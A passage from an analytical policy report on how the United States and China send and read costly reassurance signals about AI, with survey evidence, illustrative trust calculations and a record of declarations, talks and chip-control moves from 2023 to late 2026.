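The policymakers began as the most worried group, rating the threat about a point higher than the others did. None of the three reasons reassured them, and the appeal to fairness made them more worried. Lin and Ralston suggest that people who do not regard a rival as an equal hear its demand for fair treatment as a demand for more than it deserves. Some American officials may hear Beijing's demand for equal AI safety rules the same way, even if Beijing means it as a condition for cooperation.

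If the four groups were equal in size, only about 64 policymakers read each version, too few to detect a modest effect reliably or to be confident of a shift of a quarter of a point. The debt relief was also a weak signal, because lenders often restructure loans that borrowers cannot repay, and an expansionist China might do so to keep its influence. Officials who ignored it may have judged it more accurately than the think-tank researchers did.

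The promise of shared gains is harder to explain with the models, because it cost China nothing yet moved some experts as much as the debt relief moved others. Perhaps it worked by reminding them what the United States could gain. That would change their view of the payoffs but not of China, and it would still help a government that wants cooperation.

Yoder and Haynes point out that if officials reason better than students, their behaviour may come closer to Kydd's predictions. But experience does not guarantee better reasoning. Lin and Ralston cite Jeffrey Friedman's finding that when national security officials put the chance that a statement was true at 90 per cent, they were right only 58 per cent of the time. An official who is 90 per cent sure that a rival is expansionist has trust of 0.1, and needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18 to raise it to 2/3. If judgements made with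 that confidence are right only 58 per cent of the time, his trust should be 0.42, and a ratio of about 2.8 would be enough. His overconfidence can therefore lead him to dismiss a signal that should reassure him.

Keren Yarhi-Milo, whom Lin and Ralston also cite, argues that leaders and intelligence services often assess an adversary's signals differently because of their training. Convincing a president may therefore not convince the analysts who brief him, or the reverse. None of these experiments tested a serving head of government or an intelligence service at work, where colleagues argue over secret evidence for months. The experiments are good evidence that receivers differ in predictable ways, but a poor guide to exactly how much a real concession would change a cabinet's views.

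### Several audiences for one act

People other than the intended audience also see a reassuring act. It may calm a rival, alarm an ally who relies on the sender's strength, and help or hurt a leader at home. The American promotion of "democratic AI", which may offend partners who do not share its values, is an example of what CSET calls an inadvertently costly signal. The risk of offending them does nothing to reassure Beijing, because an American government bent on dominance would accept it just as readily.

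Domestic and foreign audiences may respond best to different leaders. Voters accept reconciliation more readily from a leader with a hawkish reputation. But Mattes and Weeks (2022), using two survey experiments on Americans in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, found that foreign doves elicited more cooperation than foreign hawks. So the president best able to persuade his own party to accept an AI pause may be the one Beijing is least inclined to believe. He could offset this by letting Beijing see his supporters resist. Bowen's work on Soviet leaders suggests that an open fight with the hawks would help more than an uncontested announcement.

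Foreign audiences also judge broken promises by who broke them. In a May 2024 survey experiment, 1,515 American adults read about a future in which either China or Japan announces a massive military build-up. Half read that the build-up broke the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This lowered their rating of how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments by 0.40 points for China and 0.16 for Japan on a four-point scale. The share who thought future commitments believable fell by 18 percentage points for China and 5 for Japan, though the drop for Japan could be due to chance. The broken promise had no clear effect on respondents' willingness to work with either government.

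Breaking an assurance therefore seems to damage a state's reputation, but most among its rivals, who trusted it least to begin with. Its allies, whose trust it has more reason to protect, may be lenient. If American allies treat Washington as Americans treated Japan, fear of losing their trust will do little to make Washington keep an AI promise to Beijing. The experiment also measured punishment after a breach, but that punishment makes a promise believable only if the rival expects it in advance.

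Reassuring an ally can weaken a gesture's effect on a rival. Suppose State A promises not to use AI to track State B's missile submarines. B thinks a security-seeking state is four times as likely as an expansionist one to make this promise, so it raises its estimate of the probability that A is security-seeking from 0.2 to 0.5. A's ally then complains that the promise weakens its protection, and A's defence minister assures the ally's parliament that older methods of tracking work just as well. If B thinks an expansionist A would be twice as likely to say this, its estimate falls to 0.33. A could instead have offered the ally something that B has no reason to fear, such as fuel reserves and civil-defence shelters.

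### Chinese readers and AI

Almost all of this evidence concerns Americans, but an American government designing a gesture needs to know how people in Beijing will read it. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan, 2023) reports three survey experiments conducted in China between 2019 and 2021, but they studied responses to American trade barriers, which are hostile acts. The experiments tested whether such barriers reduce public support for free trade in general, including trade with countries that had not imposed them. If distrust can spread in that way, an American chip restriction might make Chinese citizens warier of agreements unrelated to chips.

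Polls at least indicate what the Chinese public already thinks of the United States. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, report a survey from April to June 2025 in which 17 per cent of respondents saw the United States as a friend to China. A majority nevertheless wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment. Most Chinese citizens apparently don't think low trust makes cooperation pointless. Their leaders may disagree, and a poll of the public is not a safe guide to the Politburo's view.

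None of the reassurance experiments described here concerned AI, and there are reasons to expect AI gestures to be less reassuring. A compute cap is harder to understand than a cancelled debt, because an official has to know a lot about computing to tell whether a limit of 2 × 10²⁷ operations is a sacrifice. CSET warns that officials may misread signals if they lack the context to assess capabilities in an unfamiliar technology. The Chinese military researchers who studied AlphaGo were looking for signs of power, and analysts whose job is to find new threats may study a restraint mainly for clues about what it doesn't cover.

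### Checks before sending a signal

A government can look for the hostile reading before its rival does. It could ask several of its own most suspicious analysts to write the memo that an opponent of cooperation on the other side would write. Take the invented State A, which planned to cap its training runs for three months. The memo might make these points:

1. A's new data centre would not have been ready before June, so the cap delays nothing.
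2. The announcement mentions companies but says nothing about the armed forces.
3. A's technology minister told a newspaper that the pause would "protect our lead".

A can answer the first point with evidence. Suppose B's sceptics think that 60 per cent of security-seeking governments would announce the cap, as would 50 per cent of expansionist ones whose data centres were late. The ratio of the first figure to the second is 1.2, and trust rises from 0.2 to 0.23. If A shows that the power supply was connected and the chips had passed their tests in February, the sceptics might lower the second figure to 20 per cent. The ratio would then be 3, and trust would rise to 0.43. To answer the second point, A must change the cap or admit openly that it covers only companies. The third point arises from a lack of discipline, and A should agree on one explanation with its ministers before anyone speaks.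 If A has no good answer to an objection, it should expect less from the gesture.

A should say in advance what the step means, how long it will last and what would count as breaking it. Statements are easy to make, but in Powers and Strange's experiment they made good conduct more reassuring. A rival who knows the terms is also less likely to mistake permitted research for cheating. The announcement should also explain what the rival would gain. It should not accuse the rival of doing the same things or of hypocrisy, even when that is true.

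Counting friendly replies is not enough to judge how a rival received a gesture. Unofficial talks between think tanks are a convenient place to try out an idea, but in Lin and Ralston's study, think-tank researchers responded to debt relief that left policymakers unmoved. A sender that hears only from such researchers will overestimate the gesture's success. It should also seek out the officials whose job is to be suspicious and ask them what evidence would change their minds. If they name something feasible, it is probably more useful than a larger concession that the sender chose alone. If they say nothing would, the sender can save its concession until other people hold those posts.

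CSET recommends including costly signals in tabletop exercises with competitors as well as allies. B's officials could receive A's announcement of a training cap and write down what they think it commits A to do, while A's officials write down what they meant. Comparing the two would expose a misunderstanding while it was still easy to correct. The same comparison is useful after a real announcement, because Soviet officials still doubted Nixon's 1969 renunciation long after Washington thought it had made itself clear.

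## US–China reassurance moves since 2023

Most of the gestures the United States and China have made to each other on AI over the past three years were joint statements, so each government was both sending a signal and interpreting one. Each could ask what the other had given up, and whether a government determined to dominate would have signed the same text.

### Declarations and talks, 2023–2024

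On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and promised to study the risks and cooperate on them. None promised to limit or delay anything, so there was no compliance to check. An expansionist government would have signed too, since signing required little more than sending a minister, and a government that stayed away might have lost its say in later meetings. The next day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed to work with leading companies on testing models before release. Two weeks later Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.

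Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called them constructive, as China Daily reported, but they issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the two delegations saw the meeting's purpose differently. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk. China seemed to regard it more as one way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with earlier climate talks. An American official looking for technical detail could easily have mistaken this broader approach for evasion.

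The meeting took a few days of officials' time on each side, and neither government lost much when the talks lapsed. A Chinese statement of August 2024, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, pointed to a second round, but none followed under Biden. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks.

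Before and after the Geneva talks, the two governments co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. China joined an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024, and the United States joined a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity that July. This resembles the start of the exchange Osgood recommended, in which one side's small step invites another, but the steps did not get larger. The exchange revealed almost nothing about what either government wanted, because General Assembly resolutions are not binding, more than a hundred other countries sponsored each text, and refusing would have drawn more attention than joining.

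Biden and Xi made a more substantive statement in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was already US policy, but it was a bigger step for China, because Beijing had suspended arms control talks with Washington that July over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The statement included no way to verify compliance, and it covered only the decision to launch, not the AI systems that might one day detect an attack or choose the targets. Biden left office two months later, but Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes experts from both countries using the statement as the starting point for an unofficial discussion of AI and nuclear weapons.

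### China's plan for a world AI body

On 26 July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan for global AI governance at a conference in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that might be based in the city. Three days earlier the Trump administration had published its own plan, titled "Winning the Race". Many governments probably found the Chinese document more reassuring.

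However, the contrast in tone is poor evidence. China would pay to host the organisation and would gain influence over its rules, which an expansionist government would value at least as much as a security-seeking one. China also trails in advanced chips, so it benefits from a principle that technology should be widely shared. Its plan did not give the new body a right to examine Chinese laboratories or limit anything that Chinese companies or the army were about to do. Either provision would have made the plan informative.

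The US government responded with hostility. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Trump repeated this position in Shenzhen in November 2026, opposing "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. The refusal is weak evidence of American aims, because even a government that wanted only security might refuse to let a body based in Shanghai set its rules, particularly if it thought its own companies were ahead.

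### From the Beijing summit to the first round

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Four days after the summit ended, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They agreed only to talk, and neither government gave a date.

The agreement to talk came amid a good deal of hostility. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American sanctions on Chinese satellite firms and oil refineries, Chinese orders to companies not to obey the refinery sanctions, and a memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of stealing frontier AI on an "industrial scale". Agreeing to talk may therefore have taken some political effort, but neither government had to give up any measure the other disliked.

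Officials made contact again at G20 meetings shortly before the September talks. Domino Theory reported that Kratsios met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where both countries signed the "Carolina Principles" on emerging technologies. Bessent also had what he called limited exchanges on AI with Chinese counterparts.

The first round took place around 20 September, during trade consultations in the United States. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described it as the "first dialogue" on AI. It was the first only within the trade mechanism, since diplomats had already met on AI in Geneva.

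The change of host matters more than the numbering. In 2024 the American side consisted of security officials and diplomats. Now the people in charge of AI risk are also negotiating over tariffs and rare earths. Both presidents listen to them, which may not have been true of the Geneva delegations, and they can make concessions across several subjects. But a dispute over tariffs could also end the talks on AI, and either side can demand concessions in return for attending.

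### What the two governments announced in September

The presidents met in Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI that each government published afterwards. The table shows them side by side.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
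| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

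Apart from the name, the two versions match closely, which has some value because each side could have described a different agreement after the summit. The dates differ slightly, and this could still cause a dispute because only the Chinese version requires a meeting in November.

Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or names an office to receive the report. Neither mentions training runs, testing or military use. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* quotes a person involved in the Chinese negotiations who said that time had been very short and that the two sides meant to take up specific problems in November. The commentary, from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, proposes that they agree on how to classify and grade risks. It also proposes that they decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what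 happens if it fails to report them, and that they place AI within a wider framework that gives more countries a voice.

The suggestion about reporting is the most useful of these, especially the proposed consequences for failing to report, because a dishonest government could agree to an unenforced duty and break it without penalty. The wider framework conflicts with what Trump has said about global rules.

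His own description of the summit was even less encouraging. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that he wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and that China felt the same. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Xi's statement is vague, but it does not call for leaving things as they are, and it is better evidence of China's position than the president's account.

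At the summit, the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News. If an AI agent damages a military network, the military link may matter as much as the one for AI.

### Did the November round take place?

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also hoped the two sides would exchange testing practices, which went further than either government's September text. UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed a round of talks for 27 November.

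But there appears to have been no public report by early December that the round was held. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next dialogue as due that month, so its editors evidently did not count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November. Washington could argue that it did count, since "exchange" is a loose term and the presidents did discuss AI.

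The lack of reports since 27 November is some evidence that the meeting slipped. Chinese officials publicised the September round quickly. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) appeared on 21 September, and the commerce ministry briefed reporters three days later. Suppose that on 26 November an observer put the chance of a meeting the next day at 80 per cent, and expected the press to report 85 per cent of such meetings within a week or so. If no report appeared in that time, the observer should lower the estimate to about 38 per cent. The round was scheduled, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it took place, and it may have happened quietly or moved to December. Neither government could infer much about the other's aims from a delay of a few weeks.

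The incident channel is in a similar state. On 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries were creating it, according to Report.az's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident. Neither government has publicly answered these questions or announced a first test or an opening date. Until one of them does, other governments should assume that the channel has been agreed but is not yet operating.

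### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

On 20 November, the day after the presidents met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Mint reported that he added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The reported agreement is the summit's most quoted result, but VOA did not find it in any written statement released after the talks.

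According to the Chinese government, Xi told Trump that their countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control at all times (HotNews.ro, *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says he gave no details of what these would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them.

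These accounts are consistent, but they share only the general idea that people should control AI. Only Bessent's account includes the military part. He leads the dialogue for the American side, so he was in a position to know what the presidents said, but he also had a reason to report progress. China appears not to have denied his account, which modestly supports it, though Beijing might equally have seen no advantage in correcting a friendly remark that committed it to nothing in writing.

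Even if Xi said exactly what Bessent reported, it is unclear what he agreed to. Requiring a person in every military decision would rule out ship guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, while forbidding autonomy only in major actions would allow them. It is also unclear whether a commander could approve an entire operation or someone would have to approve each strike, a question raised on Centrum.cz. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

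A precise version of the promise could slow both armed forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the PLA has tried to use AI to decide and act faster than an enemy. A commander who must wait for a person to approve each step loses some of that speed. But an expansionist government could accept the vague version without changing any plans, and it would rather keep its own officers in charge anyway. It might even hope that its rival would take the promise more seriously than it did itself.

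The understanding addresses a worthwhile subject, but so far it is only a statement, and neither country gave up anything to make it. Liao thinks both countries still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. If they worked through a few together, they would learn whether they mean the same thing by a "major" action, and neither would have to trust the other to do so.

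### Chip controls and chip sales

American policy on AI chips has shaped Beijing's view more than any of these statements. Washington has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025 Trump relaxed the policy by agreeing to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. He tightened it again in the week of the Shenzhen summit. An interim Commerce Department rule increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers, according to Mint. Chinese companies had been able to use chips they could not buy by renting computing power in foreign data centres.

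Mint also reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent therefore leads both the department behind the new restrictions and the dialogue that is supposed to prevent misunderstanding. He sees no conflict between the two, but Chinese officials evidently do. Even before the rule, a China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), accused Washington of calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. On 1 December the commerce ministry said the rules on remote computing and advanced semiconductors were an attempt to suppress China's AI development. According to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*, it also complained about Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets.

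Both an American government that feared Chinese dominance and one that sought dominance itself would want controls like those in the rule. Beijing should judge the talks and the rule together, since the same administration chose both. As an invented example, suppose a security-seeking government would combine a dialogue with tighter controls half the time, and an expansionist one 60 per cent of the time. If Beijing's trust starts at 0.4, it then falls to 0.36. Had the dialogue come alone, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, trust would have risen to 0.44. Controls that are only slightly more attractive to an expansionist government can therefore cancel a gesture as weak as this dialogue.

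The H200 sales gave China chips that are useful for training AI models, and Washington cannot take back chips it has sold. An American government determined to stay far ahead would have had good reason to refuse the sales. On that reasoning, they come closer than any other move on record to a costly signal about frontier AI.

The explanation Trump gave in November undermines this reading. He said he wanted China to have only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but warned that otherwise the Chinese would "make them themselves", according to KJZZ. A state that wants to dominate would have good reason to sell older chips, because the sales weaken its rival's incentive to build its own. The government also earned money from each sale, and nobody in Washington presented the policy as reassurance. Bessent says that Chinese buyers have placed few orders because they are developing their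 own chips. So the United States has given up little, and China has shown that it places little value on the concession. The likelihood ratio is probably no higher than 1.2 or 1.3.

The lack of orders is ambiguous evidence about China's intentions, because a government would want its own supply whether it feared another embargo or was preparing for a confrontation.

Beijing's contrary signals are also hard to interpret. State media rejected the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September, but he had tied it to tighter chip controls, and even a China that sought only security would have objected to a pause that kept it behind. Trump also rejected a slowdown. These refusals show that neither government is now offering restraint, but not that either would exploit the other's restraint.

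### Judging the record

The next table gives a rough assessment of each move. The second-to-last column gives an illustrative likelihood ratio for whichever government the other is judging. China's 2025 plan is the only unilateral move in the table.

| Move | Cost | Who could check | Ratio | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | A signature | Nobody | 1.1 | Agreement to hold bilateral talks |
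| UN resolutions, March and July 2024 | Almost nothing | Anyone, from the list of sponsors | 1.0 | Each supported the other's text |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Officials' time | Both sides, but only attendance | 1.1 | A second round promised and not held |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Some freedom in nuclear command | Nobody | 1.2 | Joint affirmation, then unofficial talks |
| China's plan and world body, July 2025 | Hosting, repaid in influence | Anyone, if the body is created | 1.0 | American rejection |
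| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Almost nothing | Both, by whether talks began | 1.0 | First round four months later |
| Dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Staff, and embarrassment once reports begin | Both, if the channel operates | 1.2 | Details left for November |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Little until someone defines it | Nobody | 1.1 | Broader Chinese wording, no military limits |

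The Lima statement could deserve a higher figure, because China had just refused to discuss nuclear weapons with Washington, and a government planning to rely on automated retaliation would not have wanted to rule it out. But expansionist leaders also fear accidental nuclear war, so the statement shows at most that both leaders understood one danger of AI. Bessent's remarks after the Shenzhen summit suggest that the idea of human control survived a change of president and even widened, though Trump does not appear to have reaffirmed the statement's sentence on nuclear weapons.

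A government that intended to use AI agents for covert attacks might dislike the incident channel because a victim could use it to demand an explanation. It might also welcome the channel as a way to send false explanations. If the two governments write down what they must report, and a victim can check the details in its own network, such a government should have more to fear from the channel than to gain. Joining would then be better evidence than it is today that a government plans no such attacks. At present, the two governments are obliged only to set up some kind of channel.

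If the gestures were all independent, multiplying the ratios in the table would give about 1.9, raising trust from 0.2 to 0.32. That is just short of the trust a security-seeking state needs for a proposal with very little exposure (k = 0.25 and e = 0.5), and far short of the 2/3 it needs when k is 1. But the gestures are not independent, since a wish for calmer relations could explain nearly all of them. An observer in Beijing would also have less reason for trust, because the dialogue came with the November rule. Replacing the dialogue's ratio of 1.2 with 0.83, the ratio for the dialogue and the rule together, leaves trust at about 0.25 in the same calculation.

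None of these moves counts as costly reassurance about frontier development, because none involved a government limiting the size of a training run, delaying a model, announcing a run in advance or letting the other side examine a laboratory. The most substantive moves, in Lima and possibly Shenzhen, concern what armed forces may do with finished systems. A government could keep both promises while secretly building the most powerful AI it could, as fast as it could. The H200 sales did relate to frontier development, but they look too much like ordinary commerce and industrial strategy to reveal a peaceful aim.

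### Building trust or buying time

Supporters of the dialogue do not usually claim that it reveals intentions. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, but that talks could still help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter AI Safety China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow work on risks that both sides clearly share.

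Sceptics reply that talking requires little sacrifice and lets each government keep competing in calmer conditions. China needs time to build its own chips, and McGuire notes that it is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. Yoder's account of rising powers predicts that a state in this position will behave agreeably until it no longer has to. The United States also has reasons to want calmer relations. It needs Chinese rare earths, and if it expects to pull further ahead, it loses nothing by discussing safety in the meantime. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve the talks.

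So far the record fits the sceptics better. The 2024 talks ended after one round, and the 2026 talks have produced general language and postponed every question whose answer might constrain either government. But two months is a short time for two bureaucracies to agree on what counts as an incident. A government that delays is also not necessarily expansionist, since a frightened government also wants to avoid a crisis while it is weak. And delay may benefit both governments if they use it to set up a working channel before their AI agents cause a serious accident.

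A government's continued attendance at such talks is weak evidence of its intentions, but walking out could be much stronger evidence. Suppose 95 per cent of security-seeking governments would keep attending, and 85 per cent of expansionist ones. If a rival starts with a 0.2 probability that the government is security-seeking, one more round of talks raises it only to 0.22. Later rounds would add even less, because the same motive explains attendance at all of them. A refusal would lower the probability from 0.2 to about 0.08, unless it had an obvious innocent cause such as a new administration. Continuing a dialogue can therefore be worthwhile even when it reassures nobody, because ending it could reduce trust.

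The two explanations predict different behaviour over the next few months. A government that only wants calm will keep the agenda broad and end the talks once it no longer needs the trade truce. A government that wants the other to trust it will press for definitions and deadlines, and will report an embarrassing incident even if it could have hidden it. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). If the truce lapses and AI officials keep meeting, that will be better evidence that both governments want the channel for its own sake than anything they signed in 2026.
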